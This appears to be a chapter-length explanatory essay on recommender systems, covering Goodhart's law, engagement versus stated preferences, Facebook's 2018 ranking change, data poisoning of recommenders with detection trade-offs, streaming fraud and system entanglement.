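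Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this is true. They write

M = G + ξ

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a feed, *M* might be watch time and *G* how much a video is worth to the viewer, on the same scale.

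In a simple case, *G* and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. On average, half of any score then comes from the goal and half from the discrepancy. A video that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3, so the gap between score and worth grows from 1 to 3. The operator still gets better videos by picking higher scores, but their worth falls further below their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this shortfall "regressional Goodhart".

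An operator that selects videos by watch time can do real harm if very large discrepancies between watch time and worth are more common than very large differences in worth. Suppose watch time is a good guide for 999 videos in every 1,000, and the remaining one is a shocking clip that people watch for a long time and then regret. If the operator picks the longest-watched of ten random videos, there is a 1% chance that it picks a shocking clip. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 videos, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Viewers get a worse video because the operator chose from a larger stock, and a trial with a small stock would probably not have revealed the problem.

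El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure higher stops helping, from a strong form, where it makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimisation stays useful because exceptionally valuable items are more common than exceptionally large gaps between the measure and the goal.

For discrepancies with many extreme values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that trouble can begin once the operator keeps less than a fraction α of the options, where

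α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

and ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, α is about 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the operator would need a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows ten videos out of a million selects the top 0.001%.

This is a rough guide, and it doesn't apply to the bell curves of the simple case, where the correlation fades extremely slowly. An operator can't easily tell which case applies, because measuring the discrepancy requires observing the goal. But the formula shows that a proxy can agree closely with the goal across all the videos and still be a poor guide to the few at the top.

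### An accurate model with the wrong objective

Better data may help a model that predicts badly, but it won't help if the model already predicts well and the operator has chosen the wrong objective. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a user will watch video A for 40 seconds and video B for 25, and that she has a 30% chance of pressing "not interested" on A and a 1% chance on B. A feed that ranks by watch time will still put A first.

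The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty:

Score = expected seconds − (weight × chance of "not interested")

| Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 25.0 | A |
| 10 | 37.0 | 24.9 | A |
| 50 | 25.0 | 24.5 | A |
| 60 | 22.0 | 24.4 | B |
| 100 | 10.0 | 24.0 | B |

The two scores are equal when 40 − 0.30w = 25 − 0.01w, so w is 15/0.29, or about 52. At any lower weight, the operator could truthfully say that its feed takes "not interested" into account, but this user would still get A first. Staff have to decide how many seconds of viewing one press should cancel, because prediction can't determine that.

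A published weight is hard to interpret without its units. If the same feed measured watch time in minutes, the order would change at a weight of about 0.86.

The necessary weight also depends on how often people press the button. Suppose only a tenth as many viewers press it, so the correct predictions are 3% and 0.1%. The order then changes only at a weight of about 517. People do rarely use such buttons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 Facebook analysis which found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. If retrieval supplies only videos like A, every candidate gets much the same penalty and no weight will improve the feed.

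### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what people engage with to what they want. In February 2023, the researchers surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

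The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
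| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy for what they wanted. It failed for political tweets, where the algorithm selected much angrier material and readers preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so an operator that looked only at that measure would have missed the failure.

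Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said she wanted, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Stated wishes are therefore also an imperfect proxy for an operator that wants a less hostile feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

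The re-ranking may have had few civil tweets from the other side available, because it drew on only twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they answered questions about every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past most of them. The comparison between the two feeds is stronger evidence, because each person rated tweets from both without being told which was which.

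### What platforms learned from other signals

Platforms have tried to add users' stated wishes to their rankings. Cunningham and colleagues report the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia, representing seven large platforms, and support them with published and leaked research. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the platforms themselves, and outsiders can't check the parts that rest on participants' recollections.

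One alternative signal is a quality score, which rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by the end of three months they were watching more than a group without the change. Facebook did the reverse, removing quality terms from some users' rankings. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, so an operator that relied on them would have rejected YouTube's change and adopted Facebook's.

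Another signal is a one-question survey about a single item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people see the question, so the operator trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms said they did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

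Surveys have since become more prominent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta's earlier rules had identified. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, and it doesn't say how long the test ran.

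In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three survey questions. Two asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched her interests. The third, a new one, asked how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model predicting whether people came back the next day was right 78% of the time without survey answers and 83% of the time with answers to the new question. The other two questions made no significant difference. Adding the new signal to the ranking for 14 days raised visits per user by only 0.03%, but reduced "not interested" presses by 2.6%.

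The new survey shows that people's answers contain information missing from clicks and watch time. But Bakhshi and colleagues judged the questions by how well the answers predicted whether people would return, which is itself a measure of engagement. An operator that chose survey questions this way would discard the one about whether a video was worth watching, even though it is closer to what the operator was supposed to want.

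Researchers can also change rankings without the platforms' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Less divisive feeds therefore need not reduce engagement much. Well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms.

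### Whether engagement is the best evidence of what people want

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that actions are better evidence of what users want than survey answers, because watching a video takes time and anyone can say they would like more documentaries. Survey answers also vary with the wording. Participants in the workshop often got different results when they asked "Do you like this post?" than when they asked whether it was good for the world.

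People's long-term behaviour supports this reply. In the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by an average of 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Twitter users who had been without the algorithm since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If engagement ranking only tricked people into watching things they disliked, we might expect them to tire of it and use the platform less. On Facebook, the chronological feed also had a 70% higher share of views going to untrustworthy sources, although this was partly because the ordinary ranking included quality scores as well as engagement.

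But engagement also depends on things unrelated to what people want. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people saw versions of Reddit's feed of popular posts with the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%. If half of the readers would have engaged with it at the top, about 37% would do so lower down. Its position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought it was, and they rarely mentioned position when explaining their choices. An operator that treated engagement as a record of people's wishes would wrongly conclude that they wanted the post less.

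In the tests at YouTube and Facebook, short-term engagement was a poor guide even to long-term engagement. YouTube's change reduced engagement at first and raised it later, while Facebook's did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

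The best version of the reply would therefore rely on whether people keep coming back over months or years. This is much better evidence than a click, but people also return out of habit, or because their friends are there. By this measure, someone who opens a gambling app every day for a year and wishes she didn't would count as a success. Engagement is good evidence of what holds people's attention. It is also reasonable evidence of what they want when the two usually go together, as they seem to for most tweets. When the two differ, as with political anger, no one can detect the error by collecting more engagement data.

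### How creators respond to the weights

The discussion so far has treated the stock of items as fixed, but creators decide what to make partly based on what the feed rewards. They don't need to know the weights, because they can see which of their posts get views and copy other people's successful posts. Creators who won't adapt may lose their audience and stop posting, which also changes the stock. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move towards formats known to be engaging because they are emotionally charged, sensational or easy to share.

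Suppose the operator in the earlier example sets the penalty weight at 10, so that videos like A rank above videos like B. Creators gradually make more videos like A and fewer like B. If the operator later raises the weight to 60, there will be fewer videos like B to show, and the change will seem to work less well than it would have at the start. Creators may take months to go back to making videos like B, if they go back at all.

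### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented example is Facebook's January 2018 change to its feed. Zuckerberg said the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people would eventually leave.

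To measure how "meaningful" an interaction was, Facebook used an internal points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30, with further multipliers based on how the people were connected. According to Hagey and Horwitz, an angry comment earned at least as many points as a kind one.

Publishers noticed the effects within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even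 split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts may be self-serving, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a political party might prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. But Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

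The change did some of what Facebook intended. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. In one internal comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the change raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, based on a survey of 100,000 people, it made no difference to general well-being.

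Neither comparison could measure the full effect on what publishers and parties produced, because people who kept the old ranking could still see posts written for the new one.

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) provide some evidence about supply. They obtained lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, then collected about 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups, covering 2012 to 2023. They used data from before the change to forecast what would have happened without it. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year after the change and 22.1% above it over four years. A 15.5% rise would take a share of 18% to about 21%. The share rose because there were fewer posts about other things, while the number of political posts hardly changed.

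Zaman and colleagues collected what pages published and didn't see what Facebook showed to anyone, so they couldn't check their suggestion that the new ranking had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. A more natural reading is that pages with non-political material posted less of it, perhaps because fewer people were seeing it. The study can't confirm this either, and a forecast from earlier years can't fully separate the ranking's effect from that of the 2018 and 2020 elections.

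Facebook's staff proposed several corrections. In spring 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to be widely reshared, after finding in tests that this reduced false content. When the team asked to extend the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but unwilling to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful interactions, according to an internal memo. The company was therefore judging the correction by the same proxy it was meant to correct. In 2021 Facebook went further for political content and removed the weight on predicted comments and shares. It denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but the Polish and Spanish parties had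 complained more narrowly about what the feed rewarded.

Creators don't always change their output much when the ranking changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell sharply while Facebook was demoting news, but the organisations do not seem to have cut their output to match. Zaman and colleagues likewise found the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent after the demotion began. News organisations have reasons to publish besides their reach on Facebook, so we should expect people who post only to win attention to adapt the most.

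### Earning money from graphic videos

Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted short videos of real violence. It spoke to over a dozen people who said they ran such accounts. Nearly a dozen account managers told CBS News that graphic videos get the most attention and that the algorithm rewards videos for getting attention.

One of them, Matthew Furman, a 22-year-old student in Arizona, ran more than 40 violent pages with over 10 million followers in total. He also ran pages about orange cats and Bible quotations, but the violent ones did best. He started after noticing in July 2024 that other people's graphic pages were gaining hundreds of thousands of followers. He reposted videos that had already spread widely on Instagram. When an error at Instagram in February 2025 put violent videos into many people's feeds, he estimated that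 he gained about 200,000 followers in a day.

The accounts make money by posting promotions for businesses that can't advertise on Instagram in the ordinary way, such as gambling sites and pornography agencies. Furman claimed to have made $250,000 in a year, though CBS News could confirm only part of this from the records he provided. Operators also sell accounts to buyers, who delete the violent posts and keep the followers. An account with around 100,000 followers sells for $1,000 to $3,000.

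Real people watch these operators' videos, including some who told CBS News that they didn't want to see them, so this is a different problem from faked engagement. A model that correctly predicts those people's watch time will help the accounts grow.

The ranking isn't solely responsible, because creators also respond to what a platform removes. CBS News searched for the same thirty or so terms on Instagram and TikTok, whose feeds work in much the same way. It found 116 violent accounts with 4.4 million followers on Instagram, and 40 with 132,000 followers on TikTok. TikTok bans videos of death and injury, while Instagram removes the most graphic ones and puts warning screens over many of the others. One operator said TikTok took his posts down at once. A firm rule can make a kind of video unprofitable even when the ranking would have favoured it.

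Meta told CBS News that its policy is not to recommend violent content and to restrict anyone from making money from it. But CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram suggested to users after Instagram's own systems had flagged the accounts' posts as sensitive. It also found accounts where Instagram had put a warning on one video but not on a nearly identical one beside it.

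## Fake and hostile data

Some people who want a recommender to favour their material create fake viewers, unlike the violent Instagram pages, which relied on real ones. This is a form of data poisoning, which means inserting false behaviour or content into a recommender's data so that the model learns what the person inserting it wants. An operator can't solve this just by choosing a better proxy, because people can fake survey answers and return visits as well as clicks.

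### What makes data false

If one person runs 500 accounts that all watch the same baking lesson, the log records 500 interested viewers who don't exist. Unusual data, however, are often true. A father who plays the same lullaby 400 times in a month did play it, and the system can reasonably predict that he will play it again. Creators who adapt to the ranking also leave true records. If a baker gives her lessons alarming titles, real people still choose to click on them.

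A recorded reaction implies that a separate person encountered the item and responded to it. If no such person did, the record is false.

Data from organised fans is hard to classify because the same person can supply both true and false records. Suppose 10,000 fans agree to play a singer's new single all night with the sound off. Most of the plays are false records of listening, but the fans' decisions to follow her are still true records, because they are real people who like her. Coordination alone doesn't make data false. If the fans had agreed only to listen once on the day of release, all the plays would be true, although the model might wrongly predict the same interest a week later.

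Paid promotion is similar. When an advertisement is labelled, the operator knows that someone bought the exposure and can allow for it. An influencer who secretly takes money to praise a product deceives his viewers and may break the law, but the log of their reactions is still accurate. Paying people to press "like" falsifies the log, because they are responding to the money. Sellers of fake plays try to obscure this difference. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, they present bots (automated accounts) as a valid way for musicians to grow their brand. The plays are false even if the musician who buys them believes this.

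### The attacker's problem and the operator's

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, state the poisoning problem as one optimisation inside another. Let *D* be the true data and *F* the false data. The operator trains on both together:

θ(F) = the model with the lowest training loss on D and F combined

The attacker chooses the false data with this training in mind:

best F = the F that gives the highest payoff(θ(F))

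The payoff here is how high the trained model ranks the items the attacker wants to promote. A real attacker would also subtract the cost of producing *F*.

Training can work perfectly and still help the attacker, because it finds the model that best fits the data, and the operator doesn't know which records belong to *F*. A more powerful model may learn the false patterns more accurately.

Attackers can have other aims, such as pushing a rival's product down or making the whole system so bad that people leave it. *PORE* (2023), which proposes a defence, measures an attack by how much it reduces the overlap between a user's recommendations with and without the false accounts. This suits an attack on the whole system. It is less informative about an attack that puts a single product into everyone's top ten, because that attack could succeed fully while leaving nine of each user's ten recommendations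 unchanged.

### Why recommender systems are exposed

Most platforms let anyone open an account because they want new users. An operator can make fake accounts harder to create by asking new users for more proof of identity, but this also puts off genuine ones.

New items have little data, so a few false reactions can outweigh the genuine ones. Suppose ten people have given a film an average of 3 stars. Ten false five-star ratings raise the average to 4. If 1,000 people had rated it, the same ten false ratings would raise it only to 3.02. Rare reactions cause the same difficulty even for items that many people have seen. Kuaishou's rarest reaction has a rate of 0.2%, so a video shown 1,000 times gets two genuine ones, and 20 false ones would make up 91% of the total. Models that also learn from similar items depend less on these few records, but they still use them.

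The system then retrains on the false data automatically, sometimes within minutes, before anyone has examined them. An operator could wait a week before training on reactions from new accounts, which would give it time to find the fake ones. But the system would then learn more slowly about new users and new videos, and frequent retraining was meant to prevent that delay.

### What laboratory attacks have achieved

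An early study of these attacks, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), built on slightly earlier experiments by O'Mahony and co-authors. A shill is someone who pretends to be an impartial customer. Lam and Riedl had practical reasons to worry about shills, since their research group ran the film site MovieLens. They also knew that Sony Pictures had admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotations from critics who did not exist.

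Researchers took about a million real ratings by 7,463 MovieLens users and added between 25 and 100 fake users who gave the highest rating to 22 chosen films. They then counted how many of these films appeared in each user's top 40 recommendations. They chose 40 because half of the searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

The same fake accounts had a far larger effect on an algorithm that looked for people with similar tastes than on one that looked for films with similar ratings. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tried to achieve an effect with a much smaller share of fake accounts.

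| Experiment | False accounts, as a share of genuine ones | Effect on the promoted items | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, similar people | 1.3% | Average number in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11 | Public average ratings |
| Lam and Riedl, similar films | 1.3% | Average number in a user's top 40 rose from 0.24, but stayed below 1 | Public average ratings |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | 0.1% | Reached the top 20 of 1.1% of users | Part of the platform's data |
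| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | 0.05% | Reached the top 20 of 0.4% of users | Part of the platform's data |

Lam and Riedl's attacks barely changed the usual measure of accuracy, the average error in predicted ratings, which rose by at most 0.023 stars. An operator might notice a change of that size, since researchers sometimes treat such differences between algorithms as significant, but couldn't tell from it that anyone was promoting 22 particular films. Two decades later, Li and colleagues found a similarly small effect on a more modern recommender. Under attack, it kept between 96% and 99.7% of its success rate at including in its top 50 the items that people really chose.

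Attacks can also backfire. When Lam and Riedl used one type of false user to push the films down, the algorithm that compared films recommended them more than three times as often, and the researchers were not sure why. An attacker who can't see how a platform's algorithm works may therefore spend money promoting a competitor by accident.

### How much an attacker would have to know

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) reviews 48 papers on attacks and 46 on defences. Critics usually argue that the attacks would be impractical on a real platform because they need too many accounts or too much information.

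According to Mao and colleagues, attacks have typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Their own attack had some effect at 0.05%, or 500 accounts. If the result for Amazon books held on a million-user platform, those 500 accounts would put the item in the top 20 recommendations for about 3,800 people. This could be worthwhile for someone selling an expensive product, but it would reach only about 0.4% of users.

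The result also might not hold on a deployed platform. One of the datasets Mao and colleagues used has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of users is three accounts. They acknowledge that they measured how false data affects the model, but did not test whether an attacker could get the data past a platform's registration checks and fraud detection.

Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the platform's algorithm but has some of its data. They consider this realistic because companies such as Amazon have published large datasets for research. But a published dataset may be years old and may lack the watch times and skips that a video feed relies on. An attack trained on it may therefore work differently on the live platform, just as a new ranker tested on old logs may perform differently once deployed.

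Other attacks need even more information. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders that train partly on users' devices so that private records stay there. It reports strong effects on a chosen group of users when only 0.1% of all users are malicious. But every participant in such a system receives the model's shared settings during training, which an outsider to an ordinary platform would not see. Even then, the paper acknowledges that an attacker would find it difficult to learn exactly which items the targeted people had used.

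These studies use different systems, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the attacks with the smallest shares of false accounts require more knowledge than Lam and Riedl's did. The criticism is therefore persuasive against the claim that a stranger with a few hundred accounts could easily steer a large platform. It is weaker for small platforms and new items, where a few hundred accounts would be a large share of the data, and for attackers who can afford a great many accounts.

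### Detecting false accounts without excluding real people

Operators can look for fake accounts and remove their reactions before training. But genuine users greatly outnumber fake ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people.

Li and colleagues built a detector, SemanticShield, that works in two stages. It first picks out suspicious accounts with tests of behaviour that need little computation. It then uses a language model to assess, from the titles and descriptions of the items each of these accounts has used, whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. The researchers tested it on films, news and clothing, with one false account for every 100 genuine ones. It caught between 98% and 100% of the false accounts produced by six kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged between 0.03% and 0.53% of genuine users. It caught at least 96.7% of the false accounts from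 two kinds of attack that were not used in training.

The table applies the average results for the news data to a platform with 10,000 genuine users and 100 false ones.

| Detector | False accounts caught | Genuine users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 34 | 4,422 | 99% |
| DGA-MFCA | 81 | 1,709 | 95% |
| GAGE | 83 | 525 | 86% |
| CBS | 86 | 167 | 66% |
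| General-purpose language model, after the same first stage | 86 | 97 | 53% |
| SemanticShield | 99 | 24 | 20% |

SemanticShield does much better than the older methods, but its 20% figure depends on how common false accounts are. Suppose the attacker needs only five, the 0.05% in Mao and colleagues' experiment. At the same error rates, the detector would catch all five but also flag 24 genuine users, so 83% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. On a platform with 100 million genuine users, it would wrongly flag about 240,000.

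How much this matters depends on what the operator does with flagged accounts. Most people won't notice if it only leaves their reactions out of the training data, but suspending a genuine user's account punishes them for having odd tastes. Detectors look for accounts that differ from ordinary ones, so the father with the lullaby and people who like obscure music are probably at greater risk of being flagged than most. Ignoring their reactions would also make the recommender worse for others with similar tastes. When training SemanticShield, Li and colleagues penalised it more for missing a false account than for accusing a genuine user. That is reasonable if the consequence is mild, but an operator that suspends accounts might want the opposite.

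These results also come from favourable conditions. The researchers created the false accounts themselves, so they could train the detector on correctly labelled examples. A platform has such labels only for the false accounts it has already found. The attacks in the tests also predate the detector, whereas real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. When a language model reads item text, the text can help expose false accounts, but whoever writes it can also influence the model without using any false accounts.

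### Fraudulent music streaming

Streaming fraud is the best evidence that people fake behaviour on a large scale. Music services divide a limited pool of royalties partly by number of plays. If 8% of the plays behind a $1 million pool were fake and nobody noticed, about $80,000 would go to fraudsters instead of musicians with real listeners.

On 6 October 2026, a federal court in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison for defrauding streaming platforms and musicians of royalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith had pleaded guilty in March. Prosecutors said that between 2017 and 2024 he used thousands of false accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, and received more than $8 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives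 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). They also said that in April 2023 his songs had 81 million plays from family subscriptions to YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue.

Smith's case shows that false plays can enter a platform's records in enormous numbers for years. It is weaker evidence that they can steer a recommender, because Smith earned royalties directly from the false plays and didn't need the system to recommend his songs. But music recommenders learn from the same kind of data, so an operator that failed to remove the false plays would train on them regardless of Smith's motive.

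In January 2026, the French music service Deezer said it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of new uploads (Deezer, 2026). By June, the number was about 90,000 and the share exceeded half on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue.

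Going by Deezer's own figures, most of the streaming fraud on the platform appears to have involved music that was not AI-generated. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and 85% of those were false, the false ones would be about 2.6% of all plays, which is less than a third of the 8% that were fraudulent.

Deezer leaves out the fraudulent plays it detects when it calculates royalties. It also keeps every track it identifies as fully AI-generated out of its recommendations, partly to make the system harder to game. In July, it announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

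Deezer's detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks and misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180. Among a similar number of human-made tracks, it would wrongly flag fewer than nine. These figures come from Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies. The detector identifies how a song was made but doesn't check whether its plays are real. At least 15% of the plays of AI tracks were not found to be fraudulent, so excluding AI tracks from recommendations also excludes some music with real listeners. The rule also does nothing about fake plays of human-made music.

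Nobody has a reliable figure for the fraudulent share of plays across the industry. *How AI-generated music is emerging as a threat to streaming royalties* (Singh, 2026) reports that executives put it at nearly 10%. Dennis Kooker, a Sony Music executive, thought 5% to 10% was possible but added that "No one knows exactly" (Simpson, *We will keep enforcing our artists’ rights*). Record companies lose money to this fraud, so they have reason both to study it and to emphasise it. Deezer's 8% counts only the fraud it detected on its own service, so the true share there could be higher.

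### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been expected to do badly, won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. On 4 December, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports that described coordinated TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu and payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off. Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology. Later that month, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to investigate whether TikTok had broken the law in its handling of risks to elections, including the manipulation of its recommender system.

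These official steps are established, but there is dispute over who organised the coordinated accounts and what effect they had on TikTok's ranking and the vote. TikTok denied treating Georgescu's account differently from other candidates' accounts. Georgescu denied wrongdoing, and many real supporters also watched and shared his videos. The declassified reports were summaries without the data an outsider would need to separate these supporters' influence from that of the coordinated accounts.

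The case also involved both false accounts and paid influencers, whose videos may have drawn genuine reactions. To estimate how the false accounts affected the ranking, TikTok would have to work out what its system would have shown people without them. That estimate still would not show how many people changed their votes because of what they saw.

### After the false accounts are gone

Removing false accounts may not remove their effect, because real people may already have reacted to what the accounts promoted. Suppose the bread lesson and the cake lesson from the earlier example each have 8 clicks from 100 showings, but their true click rates are 9% for bread and 12% for cake. If false accounts add 20 showings and 20 clicks to the bread lesson, its estimated click rate rises from 8% to 23%.

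The app then shows the bread lesson to 10,000 real people, and 900 of them click. When the operator discovers the false accounts and deletes all their data, the bread lesson still has 908 clicks from 10,100 showings, an estimate of 9%. The cake lesson still has an estimate of 8%, because nobody has seen it since. The app therefore keeps showing the worse lesson, even though all the data it now uses is genuine.

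A really bad video would lose this advantage. If only 7% of viewers clicked on the bread lesson, its estimate would fall below the cake lesson's after about 1,840 more showings, even if nobody deleted the false accounts. In this simple system, false data give lasting help mainly to items good enough to keep the attention they get.

False data can also influence the ratings that genuine users give. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and co-authors in which people who saw manipulated predictions of how much they would like a film tended to rate it closer to those predictions. Lam and Riedl point out that these ratings could then influence other users. They don't know whether people's opinions had changed or only the ratings they gave, but the system would learn from the ratings either way.

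The evidence for lasting effects is therefore a plausible mechanism and an experiment on one part of it. SemanticShield's tests can't supply the missing evidence, because they use fixed datasets in which no real person reacts to the poisoned recommendations. A platform could look for lasting effects by tracking how often it recommended the promoted items before the attack, during it and for several months after deleting the accounts. It would also need to compare them with similar items that nobody had promoted, since an item's popularity can change for other reasons.

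The operator could undo the effect by discarding the genuine reactions it collected during the attack, but it would lose a lot of true information. It could instead show the cake lesson to some randomly chosen users, as it would after an unlucky start. That would correct the estimates, but it would not change any habits users had formed during the attack. People who followed an account because it seemed popular may keep following it, much as people did in the X experiment.

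## Why sound components can make a faulty system

An operator can have reliable data, well-chosen objectives and accurate models and still get a poor feed, because the models affect one another. The ranker can choose only from the videos that retrieval supplies, and retrieval learns from users' reactions to the videos the ranker showed. Engineers call this kind of dependence, where changing one part alters the behaviour of others, entanglement.

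### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience of maintaining such systems at Google to describe entanglement, which it summarizes as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns the weights on its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter the weights on all the others. Changes to training settings, the choice of data and nearly anything else that can be adjusted can also affect weights throughout the model.

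Suppose a video app's ranker uses two facts to predict whether a user will like a video: how well the topic matches her interests, and whether she follows the creator. The sign-up team then starts suggesting 50 creators to every new user, and most new users accept them all. Following a creator is now weaker evidence that a user likes the creator's videos. When the ranker is retrained, it puts less weight on following and more on topic, which also changes the feeds of earlier users who never saw the suggestions.

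Entanglement also grows when teams build on one another's models. For example, a model might predict that people will watch a certain kind of long video for 70 seconds when they actually watch for 60. Another team needs accurate figures quickly, so it adds a small model that learns to subtract 10 seconds. When the first team later fixes the original model so that it predicts 60, the second model still subtracts 10, and the final prediction falls to 50. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such fixes a correction cascade. Such a cascade can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

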